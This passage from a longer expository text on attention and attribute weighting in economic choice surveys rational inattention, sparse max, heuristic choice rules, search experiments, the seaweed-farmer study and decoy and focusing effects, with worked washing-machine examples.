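This is the sparse max's formula under a linear penalty, with λ in place of κ. In the sparse max, each additional unit of attention brings less benefit than the last, while the penalty per unit stays constant. Here the benefit per unit is constant and the penalty rises, because removing the last of the uncertainty about an attribute takes a great deal of information.

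| | One signal about the offer | A signal for each attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on age | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Weight on electricity cost | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Weight on drum size | 0.94 | 0 |
| Weight on noise | 0.94 | 0 |
| Weight on delivery time | 0.94 | 0 |
| Information taken in | 2.0 bits | 2.7 bits |
| Expected loss | 4.5 | 16 |

With separate signals, the buyer takes in more information but makes worse offers, because she spends attention on details that cancel out in the sum. She ignores drum size, noise and delivery time because of the restriction on signals. Gabaix argues that once economists give up the single signal, they have no real reason to keep entropy, since other cost functions would work similarly. He is right at least about the ignored attributes, since any cost function will produce them if even the smallest amount of information about an attribute has a positive marginal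 cost.

Average offers alone cannot distinguish this buyer from one who follows the sparse max. But the sparse-max buyer always makes the same offer for the same machine, while reading errors make this buyer's offers vary, with a standard deviation of about $39 under the weights in the table. Repeating the same choice can therefore distinguish the two theories, provided the variation comes from attention and not from passing moods or slips of the hand.

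### Nominal and real wages

When each attribute has its own weight, a person's judgment depends on how the information is divided into attributes. Gabaix gives the example of predicting real wage growth, which is nominal wage growth minus inflation. Suppose someone gets the two figures separately and gives nominal growth a weight of 0.9 but inflation only 0.5. If both rise by four percentage points, real growth hasn't changed. But she perceives a rise of 3.6 points in nominal growth and two points in inflation, so she thinks real growth has risen by 1.6 points. Economists call this nominal illusion. If she gets real wage growth as a single figure, she doesn't need to account for inflation separately, and the illusion disappears.

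Someone who can choose any signal makes the same prediction in both frames. In each, she gets a noisy reading of real wage growth and underreacts to it by the same fraction. When wages and prices rise together, on average she correctly perceives no change in real wages.

Gabaix thinks it is realistic for the model's predictions to depend on the frame, since it matters in practice whether a shop shows the tax separately or includes it in the price. But the modeller then has to decide how people divide a choice into attributes. Suppose a machine's electricity and water costs vary independently and each has a squared importance of 8. If λ is 9, a buyer who reads them separately ignores both. If the label combines them as "running costs", the squared importance is 16 and she gives the total a weight of 0.44. To predict which attributes people ignore, a theory therefore also has to explain what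 they treat as one attribute, and neither model does.

### Several decisions at once

A person can choose any signal she likes and still ignore something if she has more than one decision to make. Kőszegi and Matějka (2020), in *Choice Simplification*, study someone who decides how much to spend on each of several goods when her tastes or opportunities vary. In their simplest example she has two goods and spends y₁ and y₂ on them. Her utility is

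(x̄ + x₁)y₁ + (x̄ + x₂)y₂ − ½y₁² − ½y₂² − θy₁y₂ − (y₁ + y₂).

Here x̄ is her usual taste for either good, and x₁ and x₂ are independent shocks with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last term is the value of the money she spends. If θ (theta) is positive, the goods are substitutes, like concerts and films, so having more of one makes the other less appealing. If θ is negative, they are complements.

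Suppose she can find out exactly one thing: x₁, x₂, their difference or their sum. It helps to describe her spending by its difference and its total as well. The best choices are

y₁ − y₂ = (best guess of x₁ − x₂) / (1 − θ),

y₁ + y₂ = (2(x̄ − 1) + best guess of x₁ + x₂) / (1 + θ).

For concerts and films, let θ be 0.5. The difference between her spending on the two should change by twice any change in the difference between her tastes for them, but her total spending should change by only two thirds of any change in the sum of those tastes. Learning the difference in tastes raises her expected utility by 1, learning one of the two tastes by 0.67, and learning their sum by 0.33. So she thinks about which of the two she would rather do and not about whether this is a good month for going out.

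As a result, her total spending never changes. If x̄ is 4 and the units are tens of dollars, she spends $40 every month. When concerts are half a unit more attractive than films, she spends $25 on concerts and $15 on films. When both become more attractive by a full unit, she should spend $53, but she still spends $40. Kőszegi and Matějka equate this with mental budgeting, the habit of setting aside separate sums for purposes such as entertainment or clothing, even though the money could be spent on anything.

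With complements, the values of learning the difference and the sum are swapped. If θ is −0.5, she learns the sum and not the difference, so she changes how much she buys but always divides it equally. Kőszegi and Matějka link this to naive diversification, in which people spread money evenly over the available options. They also describe a car buyer who only asks herself whether she wants an economy car or a luxury one, without thinking separately about the engine, the seats and the sound system.

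The result doesn't depend on limiting her to one fact. If she can choose any signal at a cost of λ per unit of information, she puts a weight of 1 − λ(1 − θ) on the difference and 1 − λ(1 + θ) on the sum, or zero where these are negative. For concerts and films, she has a fixed budget when λ is between 0.67 and 2. Below 0.67, she also thinks a little about the total, and her budget becomes soft. Above 2, she thinks about neither the difference nor the total.

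Kőszegi and Matějka extend this to many goods. They rank combinations of shocks by how much a person would lose from a mistake about each, and the person ignores those below a cutoff. The buyer of the second-hand machine dropped none of her five attributes because she had only one decision to make, so the only combination that mattered was the one that determined the right offer. Someone with several decisions has several combinations to learn about, some less valuable than others. But the person ignores a combination, such as how good entertainment is in general this month, rather than an attribute in the ordinary sense.

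The evidence for these patterns is older than the theory. Many households used to keep money for different purposes in separate envelopes or tin cans, and many employees divide their retirement savings equally among the available funds. In an experiment by Itamar Simonson, students chose snacks for three classes. Of those who chose all three in advance, 64 percent picked three different snacks, compared with 9 percent of those who chose one at the start of each class. Kőszegi and Matějka explain this by a taste for variety, which makes the snacks complements, together with uncertainty about future tastes. But students who overestimated how soon they would tire of a snack would also have picked different snacks in advance.

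Another well-known explanation for mental budgets is that people use them to stop themselves overspending. The attention theory predicts, more specifically, that the goods that substitute best for one another should share a budget. To test this, Kőszegi and Matějka suggest measuring substitution from how people respond to changes they know about in advance, since attention costs do not distort those responses. They acknowledge that one finding doesn't fit the theory. People count a restaurant meal as food or entertainment depending on which budget has more money left, but in the theory the goods alone determine the budgets.

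### Choosing one option from a menu

A shopper who picks one machine from a row has no amount to set. Matějka and McKay solve this case for any prior. If λ is positive, the probability that she chooses option i is

Pᵢ = Qᵢ e^(vᵢ/λ) / (Q₁ e^(v₁/λ) + … + Qₙ e^(vₙ/λ)),

where vᵢ is the option's true value and Qᵢ is the probability that she would choose it judging by her prior alone, averaged over everything she might learn. When the options look alike beforehand, the Qs are equal and cancel out. What remains is the multinomial logit, perhaps the most widely used statistical model of choice. Its usual justification is that people judge values with a random error from one particular distribution, the extreme value distribution, and Matějka and McKay note that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason for that choice.

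The formula is easier to interpret as log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities:

ln(P₁/P₂) = ln(Q₁/Q₂) + (v₁ − v₂)/λ.

The shopper is comparing machine A, which costs $800 including electricity, with machine B, which costs $760. If they look alike beforehand and λ is $40, the log odds in favour of B are 1, and she chooses it 73 percent of the time. If B's price is $20 lower, the log odds rise to 1.5 and the probability to 82 percent. Lowering its electricity cost by $20 instead has the same effect. Only the total value enters the formula, so changes of equal value in any attribute move the log odds equally.

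This equal-response prediction is a good test because it holds for every λ. A shopper with an attention weight of 0.4 on electricity would fail it, since $20 off her electricity bill would affect her choice only as much as $8 off the price. A shopper facing the entropy cost makes many mistakes, but they don't systematically favour machines with low prices and high running costs. As with the single offer, no attribute drops out, but some options may, because the best Q for an unpromising machine can be exactly zero.

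The prediction requires her prior to stay the same, so the change must be something she learns about only by paying for information. If the shop advertises the price cut in its window, she knows about it before she starts, and the Qs change as well.

The theory also has an advantage over the sparse max, which lacks axioms. Matějka and McKay show that, when at least three options have some chance of being chosen, their formula is equivalent to two conditions on choice probabilities. The first is that if only a third option's outcome changes, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing the other two stays the same. The second is that when two options lead to the same outcome, the ratio between their probabilities does not depend on what that outcome is. An experimenter can test both conditions without knowing how much anyone values the outcomes.

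Measuring λ is harder. Doubling every value has the same effect on choices as halving λ, so choices reveal only the ratio of the values to λ. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by paying known amounts of money. Econometricians are now working on data where the values are unknown. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) lets the cost of information vary with observed characteristics, while *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) assumes that each person knows her own cost and that her prior does not depend on it.

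### When some attributes are cheaper to process

When the cost of information is based on entropy, every bit costs the same, whatever it is about. Kőszegi and Matějka count this as an advantage, because what people learn then depends only on how useful it is, not on the modeller's assumptions about costs. But it is wrong as a description of perception. Maćkowiak and colleagues discuss experiments in which people judge numbers of balls. Telling 49 balls from 51 is much harder than telling 10 from 90, yet both tasks take one bit if the two possibilities in each pair are equally likely. They think entropy would apply better if the numbers were written on the screen. Similarly, a shopper can easily tell 52 decibels from 54 by reading two labels, but not by listening to the machines.

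Theorists have responded with cost functions that make similar states more costly to tell apart, or that differ between dimensions. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) derives one such replacement for Shannon's measure. These functions are harder to work with, and Kőszegi and Matějka say that most of them would make their own problem difficult or impossible to analyse. Maćkowiak and colleagues add that many conclusions, such as people learning more about what matters more, hold under other cost functions. The equal-response prediction does not hold, because it requires a uniform price of information.

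The simplest change is to give each attribute in the separate-signal model its own cost λᵢ. If electricity cost is in small print and its λᵢ is 18, its weight falls from 0.75 to 0.5. If drum size is on a large sticker and its λᵢ is 3, its weight rises from zero to 0.67. The buyer then gives drum size more weight than electricity cost, which is twice as important. Separate λᵢs have the same weakness as separate κs in the sparse max, because they can fit almost any set of weights.

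*Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) separates the cost of learning about the world from the cost of identifying which option has which characteristics, adding only one parameter. When options are costly to identify, people become more likely to choose characteristics that are common on the menu, and they can choose a clearly inferior option by mistake.

*Discrete Choice in Marketing through the Lens of Rational Inattention* (Turlo, Fina and colleagues, 2023) divides attributes into simple ones, which people observe without effort, and complex ones, which take effort to learn. Its example is a car with a list price that anyone can read and a discount that applies only to some models. A simple attribute affects the choice both through the option's value and through the prior, which changes Q. A dollar off the list price can therefore affect the choice more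 than a dollar of discount, even though the buyer values them equally.

The list price also determines whether she looks into the discount. Suppose a washing machine is worth $600 to a buyer, and half of all machines come with a $100 rebate whose conditions are tedious to check. At a list price of $500 she buys either way, and at $750 she never does, so she has no reason to read the conditions. At $650 the machine is worth buying only with the rebate. If λ is $40, she learns enough that she buys 78 percent of the time when the rebate applies and 22 percent of the time when it doesn't.

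The rebate could change the right decision at any list price between $600 and $700, but under the model's optimality condition she checks it only between about $625 and $675. At $620 she buys without checking, since the most she can lose is $20. Someone who watched her only at that price would conclude that she doesn't care about rebates.

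## Inspecting attributes one by one and learning which to ignore

The sparse max and rational inattention predict how much weight a buyer ends up giving each attribute, but not what she looks at first or how she decides she has seen enough. Psychologists have mostly studied these questions. They write a choice rule as a procedure someone could carry out mentally, count the steps it takes, and check whether people look for information in the order the procedure implies.

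### Rules that skip attributes

Suppose a buyer has rated three washing machines from 0 to 10 on five attributes. Higher ratings are better, so a cheap machine gets a high rating for price and a quiet machine gets a high rating for noise.

| | Weight | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 5 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Electricity cost | 4 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Drum size | 3 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
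| Noise | 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Delivery time | 1 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **92** | **96** | **105** |

If she multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up the results, she buys C. Under the lexicographic rule, she chooses the option that is best on the most important attribute and looks at the second attribute only to break a tie. She therefore buys A, the cheapest, without learning that it uses the most electricity.

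The psychologist Amos Tversky studied a looser version of the lexicographic rule, in which small differences also count as ties. If the buyer ignores differences of two points or less, A and B tie on price, and she prefers B for its electricity cost. B and C first differ by more than two points on noise, so she prefers C. But A and C differ by three points on price, so she prefers A. Her preferences form a cycle, which can't happen if she gives each machine a total score and picks the highest.

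Tversky also proposed elimination by aspects, in 1972. In the simplest form of this rule, the buyer sets a minimum rating for each attribute, say 5, then checks the attributes in order of importance and drops any machine that falls short. All three machines pass on price. A fails on electricity cost and C fails on drum size, so she buys B without looking at noise or delivery time. Each of the three rules leads to a different purchase from the same ratings.

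In Tversky's own version the order of the attributes is random, with important ones more likely to come early. The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* trace the idea to a book from the early 1960s by Frank Restle, in which each option is a set of aspects that it either has or lacks. The person picks an aspect, and if only one of two options has it, she chooses that option. Otherwise she picks another. The probability that she chooses A over C is then

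P(A) = v(aspects only A has) / [v(aspects only A has) + v(aspects only C has)],

where v is the total value of the aspects. If a rating of at least 5 counts as an aspect, only A has a big enough drum, worth 3, and only C has low electricity costs and low noise, worth 4 + 2. She chooses A a third of the time. Both machines pass on price and delivery time, so these have no effect.

Take-the-best, which Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed in the 1990s, works like the lexicographic rule but answers questions of fact, such as which of two cities is larger. The person checks yes-or-no clues, starting with the most reliable, and bases the answer on the first clue that separates the two options. Suppose the buyer is guessing whether A or C will last longer, and uses the same pass marks as clues in the order of the table. Both pass on price, but only C passes on electricity cost, so she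 guesses C. Because such questions have a right answer, researchers can measure how often the rule is correct without knowing anyone's preferences.

### Counting mental operations

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, compared the effort these rules take by breaking them down into elementary operations, such as reading a value, comparing two values, adding, multiplying and eliminating an option. If the buyer knows her weights by heart, the weighted sum takes 44 operations (15 readings, 15 multiplications, 12 additions and 2 comparisons). The lexicographic rule takes about 9 (four comparisons to find the largest weight, three readings of the price ratings and two comparisons between them). Elimination by aspects takes 29 on this table if she also knows her minimums. Its count depends on the ratings, because an option that fails early doesn't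 have to be checked on later attributes.

These totals treat every operation as equally hard. Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, tested that assumption by training seven adults to use six different rules for choosing between job candidates. Boxes on a computer screen hid the candidates' scores, and a box opened only if the person moved the mouse to it in the order the rule required. Bettman and colleagues also counted each look at a weight, which raises the total in the example to 59 for the weighted sum and to at least 14 for the lexicographic rule.

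A model with a separate time for each kind of operation explained 84 percent of the variance in decision times, while the number of readings alone explained 75 percent. A reading took about 1.2 seconds, including the mouse movement, while an addition took 0.8 seconds and a multiplication 2.2 seconds. With six candidates and four attributes, people needed 155 seconds on average for the weighted sum, 47 for the lexicographic rule and 31 for elimination by aspects. Much of the time saved by skipping an attribute therefore comes from avoiding the arithmetic.

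The fit rose to 90 percent when the times could differ between people. In a final session, participants could use any rule they liked, and the three who were slowest at arithmetic spread their looks less evenly over the attributes and candidates. We would expect this from processing costs, but the comparison is only of three people with four. Time is also an imperfect measure of effort, since its correlation with the effort people reported was only 0.29.

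### When skipping attributes works well

Payne and colleagues simulated ten rules on randomly generated problems with two, five or eight options and two, five or eight attributes. They scored each rule by dividing its improvement over a random pick by the full weighted sum's improvement, so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is as good as the weighted sum. In some runs, they stopped the rule after 50 operations and took the best option so far, or a random one from those not yet eliminated.

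| Rule | Average operations, no limit | Similar weights | Unequal weights | Similar weights, 50-operation limit | Unequal weights, 50-operation limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Equal weights | 85 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Lexicographic | 60 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Elimination by aspects | about 87 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

When the weights are very unequal, the lexicographic rule achieves 90 percent of the possible improvement with less than half the operations. When the weights are similar, the equal-weights rule, which reads everything and ignores the weights, is better. A tight limit on operations hurts the weighted sum most because that rule evaluates one option completely before starting the next. With eight options and eight attributes, it needs 400 operations, so after 50 it has barely begun the second option.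 Someone in a hurry can therefore choose better by comparing all the options on one or two attributes than by starting a thorough evaluation that she can't finish.

The equal-weights rule did well partly because the problems in the table could include an option that was worse than another on every attribute, which made them easier. When Payne and colleagues removed such options, the rule's score without a time limit fell from 0.89 to 0.41 for similar weights and from 0.67 to 0.27 for unequal ones. The lexicographic rule's score hardly changed.

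Payne and colleagues tested whether people switch rules in the way the simulation suggests by having 16 students at Duke University make 40 choices each. Every choice was between four gambles with the same four possible events but different payoffs, up to $9.99. The events served as the attributes, and their probabilities as the weights. The students moved a mouse to open boxes showing the payoffs and probabilities, and at the end they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. They had 15 seconds for half of the choices and unlimited time for the rest.

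With the 15-second limit, the students opened 17 boxes per choice instead of 35, and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. The share of time they spent on the most likely event rose from 37 to 40 percent. Payne and colleagues also scored the order in which the students opened boxes, from −1 if every move went to another gamble on the same attribute to +1 if every move stayed within one gamble. The average score fell from −0.22 to −0.28 under time pressure, a small shift towards comparing gambles attribute by attribute.

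The evidence for this last shift is weak. Its p-value was 0.059, and the test treated hundreds of choices by 16 people as nearly independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. In a second experiment, ten students with a 25-second limit sped up and perhaps focused slightly more on the most likely event, but they did not change the order in which they looked at the information. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first work faster, then drop less important information, and change their decision rule only as a last resort. Both experiments fit this sequence, although no single group faced all the time limits.

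The probabilities had a much clearer effect. When they were very unequal, the index moved from −0.12 to −0.37 in the first experiment and by a similar amount in the second. Unequal weights make the lexicographic rule more accurate but don't reduce the effort it takes, so the students seem to have cared about accuracy as well as effort. With practice, their accuracy score under the 15-second limit rose from 0.33 in the first half of the session to 0.63 in the second, about the same as with unlimited time.

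### Choosing the next look

A buyer can decide what to inspect next after each thing she sees, instead of settling on a rule before she starts. Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2006) tested a model of this behaviour, called directed cognition, in *Costly Information Acquisition*. In the model, she works out how much each possible inspection could improve her choice, as though she had to choose immediately afterwards, and picks the one with the largest expected improvement for its cost.

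This is short-sighted because it leaves out what she could do after the next look. The first experiment used games in which those later steps matter. In one game, a player chooses between $1 for certain and two risky prizes. One prize pays $21 with probability 0.09, the other pays $10 with probability 0.76, and each otherwise pays nothing. Before choosing, she can spend $1 per prize to find out whether it pays.

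If she could check only one prize, she should check the $10 one. It would improve on the certain dollar by $9 with probability 0.76, so the expected gain after the $1 fee is $5.84, compared with $0.80 for the long shot. Directed cognition therefore predicts that she checks the $10 prize first. But the best plan is to check the long shot first, because she can still check the $10 prize if the long shot fails. If she starts with the $10 prize and wins, checking the long shot is no longer worth the fee.

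The players were 129 Harvard students. In the five games where the two theories disagreed, 63 percent of first moves followed directed cognition and 34 percent followed the best plan. Where the theories agreed, 74 percent of first moves matched both. However, following the short-sighted order costs a player very little. In the game above, a player who follows it earns $7.03 on average, compared with $7.11 under the best plan. The students may have been unable to find the better order, or may have had little reason to look for it.

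The second experiment was closer to shopping. In each game, players chose among eight options. Each option had ten attributes, shown as numbers, and paid their sum in cents. Only the first column of numbers was visible at the start. Its numbers varied most, and the variance fell steadily with each column, so the last column mattered least. Players could click to uncover the other numbers one at a time. In some games they had between 10 and 49 seconds, and in others they had 25 minutes to divide among as many games as they liked.

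A look is worth something only if it could change which option the player picks. If an option is x cents ahead of or behind its closest rival, and the numbers she is about to uncover have a standard deviation of σ in total, the expected benefit is

σφ(x/σ) − |x|Φ(−|x|/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. Gabaix and colleagues give the example of an option that is 51 cents behind the leader. Uncovering its next three numbers, with σ at 63.2, has an expected benefit of 7.5 cents, or 2.5 cents per box. Uncovering just one would yield only 1.7 cents, because a single number is unlikely to close such a gap.

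The player should therefore concentrate on options close to the lead and on attributes that vary a lot. Gabaix and colleagues report that the model predicted the overall pattern of which boxes people opened. In this model, an attribute can matter for one option and not for another. A buyer might read the warranties of the two machines she likes best and ignore the other six. The sparse max, by contrast, gives the warranty the same weight for every machine.

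The model also determines when to stop searching, based on the cost of opening a box. Gabaix and colleagues estimated this cost at 0.49 cents from the students' expected pay and the time they took per box. The researchers had to lower it to 0.18 cents for the model to match the number of boxes students opened when they could divide their own time. So the students searched more than the value of their time justified, at least under the model.

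Finding the best search plan for these games requires tracking 17 quantities at once, which was beyond the supercomputers of the time. Directed cognition splits the problem into eight small ones. In the games with a fixed time limit, it still earns at least 91 percent of what the best plan would. But Gabaix and colleagues assume that working out the value of each look takes no effort, which they admit is unrealistic. The formula above is harder than adding up ten numbers, so people would have to estimate its answer by intuition.

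### Attributes that people never learn about

All these procedures start from some idea of which attributes matter, and the obvious source of that idea is experience. Joshua Schwartzstein's model of selective attention describes how people can fail to learn from it. A person who believes that an attribute is irrelevant doesn't record it, so she can't find out that it was relevant.

Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, apply the model to a farmer who works many plots for two seasons. His harvest depends on several inputs, such as the spacing of his plants. He starts with a belief about how likely each input is to matter, and attending to an input has a fixed cost. If he attends to an input, he chooses its level and remembers it. If he doesn't, its level varies at random from plot to plot and he remembers only the harvest.

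Suppose keeping track of an input costs a farmer effort worth $10, and he thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that it could add $200 to next season's income. The expected gain is $2, so he ignores it. If the input does matter, his harvests at many different levels of it could have shown him so, but he has no record of the levels. His belief therefore stays the same, and he ignores the input again next season. He would also ignore an input that he thought had a one in ten thousand chance of adding $20,000, so the loss can be far larger than the cost of attention. Hanna and colleagues prove that the loss has no upper limit. In rational inattention, by contrast, people know what is worth attending to, which keeps their losses in proportion to the cost.

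More seasons would make the farmer more willing to look, since he could use what he learned for longer. He therefore stays trapped only if he initially thinks the input is very unlikely to matter or doesn't think far ahead. This can happen even if he has heard of the input. Doctors, for example, dismissed hand-washing long after others had suggested that it might prevent deaths in childbirth, and took such links seriously only with the germ theory of disease.

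#### The seaweed farmers

Hanna and colleagues tested the model with seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia. The farmers cut seaweed from the last harvest into pieces called pods, tie the pods to lines in shallow water, and harvest them after 35 to 40 days. They had farmed seaweed for 18 years on average. In a survey of 489 farmers, 86 percent could not say how big their pods were, and 87 percent would not guess the best size. Only 1 or 2 percent had no answer when asked about the distance between lines or the best distance between pods.

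The researchers then tested whether pod size mattered in trials on the plots of 117 farmers. For 65 of them, they sorted the pods the farmer had cut as usual into small, medium and large, and planted each group on separate lines. For the other 52, they planted pods with a wider range of weights and also compared spacings of 15 and 20 centimetres between pods.

In the first group, the median farmer could expect to earn 7 percent more by always using the best of his own three pod sizes instead of his average size. In the second group, which tried a wider range of sizes, the figure was 38 percent. Most farmers already spaced their pods about 15 centimetres apart, which was the better distance for 80 percent of those who tested it. As the model predicts, the farmers did well on spacing, which they noticed, but badly on pod size, which they didn't.

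These gains are projections from a single harvest, since nobody measured the farmers' later incomes. The 7 percent is probably somewhat too high, because chance tends to inflate the best of three noisy averages. But each trial had around 300 pods, and in the second group the differences between sizes were statistically significant for every farmer.

The farmers had helped with the planting and weighing and had seen all the raw numbers. But when the researchers returned, these farmers had not changed their pod size significantly compared with a control group, which suggests that a lack of data was not their only problem. The researchers then gave each farmer a simple table of his own results and talked him through it, pointing out the best size. Two months later, the share of these farmers who reported a change in technique was 16 percentage points higher than in the control group, and their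 pods were about 7 grams heavier relative to the control group's, on a baseline average of 106 grams.

The effect of the table is less certain than the survey results. The 7-gram effect is significant only at the 10 percent level, and not even then when each farmer is compared with himself. The difference between the effects before and after the table is significant for pod size but not for the reported changes. Hanna and colleagues mention in a footnote that farmers whose best size was larger than their usual one had increased their pod size at both follow-up visits, including the one before the table, so some of them may have learned from the trial itself. The table also included a recommendation, although only about 10 percent of farmers had said they would change their methods on the advice of the government or a charity.

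### Fewer attributes as protection against noise

Besides saving processing costs, using few attributes can reduce what statisticians call overfitting. A person who learns the importance of attributes from a small number of cases will mistake some coincidences for real effects. She may judge new cases better by leaving out minor attributes, even if considering them takes no effort.

The buyer in the second-hand washing machine example knew exactly how each attribute should change her offer. A dealer might have to estimate these effects from past sales, with prices that scatter by $100 around the right values for reasons unrelated to the machine. If importance s is measured in tens of dollars, the variance of this scatter, v, is 100. If the attributes are uncorrelated, leaving one out adds s² to the dealer's average squared error on the next machine, while using it with an effect estimated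 from n sales adds roughly v/n.

After 20 sales, v/n is 5, so the dealer should use age, electricity cost and drum size, whose squared importances are 100, 36 and 9, and ignore noise and delivery time, at 4 and 1. After 200 sales, v/n is 0.5 and he should use all five. The sparse max with a fixed penalty uses the same rule, with a buyer considering an attribute only if s² is at least 2κ. Someone who saw the dealer use only three attributes after 20 sales couldn't tell whether he was saving effort or guarding against estimation error.

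Supporters of take-the-best have often used this argument, because in small samples the rule can predict better than a regression that uses every clue. In *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) examined it with a family of statistical models that start from a prior belief about the clues' weights and update it with data. With a very weak prior, the model is ordinary regression. As the prior becomes infinitely strong, the model makes the same decisions as take-the-best or, in another version, as tallying, which counts the clues in favour of each option. In their simulations, models with priors of intermediate strength predicted best. They conclude that, when computation is not a constraint, it is better to reduce the weight of doubtful information than to discard it.

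The same is true of the dealer. If he has a fair idea of each attribute's importance, his best policy is to multiply each estimated effect by

s² / (s² + v/n).

After 20 sales this is 0.95 for age, 0.44 for noise and 0.17 for delivery time. The formula matches the attention weight under the sparse max's quadratic penalty, with v/n in place of 2κ, and is likewise never exactly zero. Random variation in the data is therefore a good reason to underreact to minor attributes, but ignoring them completely only roughly approximates the best response. Even a small additional processing cost would make ignoring them worthwhile.

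Experiments can separate the two reasons by telling people the weights, so they don't have to estimate them. Payne and colleagues in effect did this by letting students look up the exact probability of every event. The students still opened half as many boxes when they had only 15 seconds. A time limit makes processing harder but doesn't make the probabilities less reliable, so overfitting can't explain the difference.

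The two theories also differ on how experience should change the number of attributes people consider. The cutoff for avoiding overfitting falls as cases accumulate, so people should gradually take up more attributes. A cutoff set by processing costs should stay the same unless practice makes processing easier. The seaweed farmers still ignored pod size after many harvests, even though it mattered, which is hard to explain as caution about small samples. Thinking about pod size need not have taken much effort, though, because in Schwartzstein's model a mistaken belief and a tiny processing cost are enough for someone to ignore an attribute.

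A more direct test would separately vary the effort of combining attributes and the number of sales dealers learn from. One group of dealers could get a calculator that combines all five attributes for them, but the same 20 sales to learn from. Another could get 200 sales and no calculator. If dealers ignore noise and delivery time to save effort, the calculator should lead them to use these attributes. If they ignore them to avoid overfitting, only the extra sales should have that effect.

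## Attribute weights that depend on the options available

A shopper prefers a cheap washing machine to a better, more expensive one. The shop then adds a third machine that she doesn't want, and she buys the better of the first two instead. Choices are context-dependent when adding an option that nobody picks changes how people choose among the others. Someone who fixes her attention weights before she sees the options can't behave like this, because the third machine doesn't change the scores she gives the first two. Several economists have therefore proposed that the weights depend on the options available, but they disagree about the direction of the effect.

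### Decoys and compromises

Suppose a shop sells machine A for $500 and machine B for $600, and their quality ratings are 60 and 80. The shop then adds a decoy that costs $700 and also has a rating of 80. B dominates the decoy, meaning that it is at least as good on every attribute and better on one. A doesn't dominate the decoy, because A has lower quality. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that such a decoy makes more people choose B, which is called the attraction effect. Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019), in *A Model of Relative Thinking*, cite later demonstrations with lotteries, job candidates and hypothetical policies, as well as some with real stakes.

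The compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson described in 1989, is a tendency to choose the middle option. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, give an example with toasters. Most people prefer a good toaster for $20 to a somewhat better one for $30. When a slightly better toaster for $50 is also available, they switch to the one for $30.

A menu can also change choices by conveying information. Someone who knows little about toasters may conclude from the $50 model that quality is worth paying for, so her choice could change even if her attention did not. Bushong and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because similar effects occur when people choose between lotteries described by a prize and a chance of winning it, which leaves little to infer. They are less convinced that attraction effects matter much outside the laboratory.

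### Focusing on large differences

Kőszegi and Szeidl (2011), in *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice*, assume that people focus more on the attributes in which their options differ more. The range of an attribute, Δ, is the difference in utility between the best and worst option in the menu on that attribute. The person chooses the option with the highest value of

g(Δ₁)u₁ + g(Δ₂)u₂ + … + g(Δₙ)uₙ,

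where uₖ is the utility of the option's level on attribute k, and g increases with the range. This is the principle of contrast in its simplest form. The weights affect what she chooses but not how much she enjoys it afterwards, so she can make mistakes.

Her typical mistake is to favour an option with one large advantage over an option with many small ones. Kőszegi and Szeidl call this a bias towards concentration. In one of their examples, a buyer can pay for a laptop with $899 now or with 24 monthly payments of $39, which add up to $936. If she treats each payment date as an attribute, she compares one difference of $899 with 24 differences of $39. She chooses the instalments if

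g(899) × 899 > g(39) × 936,

so the large payment needs only about 4 percent more weight than a small one. If she could instead pay $936 in one sum a month later, each option would have a single advantage. The larger difference would also get the larger weight, and she would correctly pay $899 now. In such balanced choices the bias disappears.

The same bias can make a person who doesn't discount the future look impatient. Suppose that exercising on any of the first 100 days costs her 80 units of utility that day and brings her 1 unit on each of 100 later days. Exercising is always worth it, but each morning she compares one difference of 80 with a hundred differences of 1, and she stays at home if g(80) is more than 1.25 times g(1). If she could commit in advance to exercising on all 100 days, she would compare a cost of 80 on each of those days with benefits that add up to 100 on each later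 day. This choice is balanced, so she would commit.

Kőszegi and Szeidl cite a study of students whom a university had assigned to dorms at random. Students' predictions of their own happiness depended heavily on features that varied a lot between dorms, such as location, and not on features that varied little, such as social life. Their actual happiness didn't follow this pattern. The finding supports the general idea that people focus more on attributes that differ more, but it is about predictions, not choices, and it doesn't show that the range is the right measure of how much options differ. Kőszegi and Szeidl use the range mainly because it is simple, and they knew of no evidence on how the number and spread of options affect focus.

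### Differences that shrink in a wide range

Bushong and colleagues' theory of relative thinking starts from the opposite observation, called normalization: a fixed difference seems smaller against a wider range, as an inch looks smaller on a yardstick than on a ruler. Paying extra for a convenient flight, for example, feels like a bigger sacrifice when fares run from $400 to $450 than when they run from $200 to $800. The person maximises the same kind of sum as in focusing, but the weights w(Δ) fall as the range Δ grows.

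They add a second assumption, that w(Δ) × Δ rises with the range. A given difference looks smaller in a wide range, but the full width of a wide range still counts for more than the full width of a narrow one. Someone choosing between an apple and an orange therefore still picks the one she likes better. For some results they also assume that w never falls to zero or becomes infinite. One function that meets all these conditions is

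w(Δ) = (1 − ρ) + ρ/(Δ + ξ),

where ρ (rho) is between 0 and 1 and sets the strength of the effect, and ξ (xi) is a positive constant. When ρ is zero, the range has no influence.

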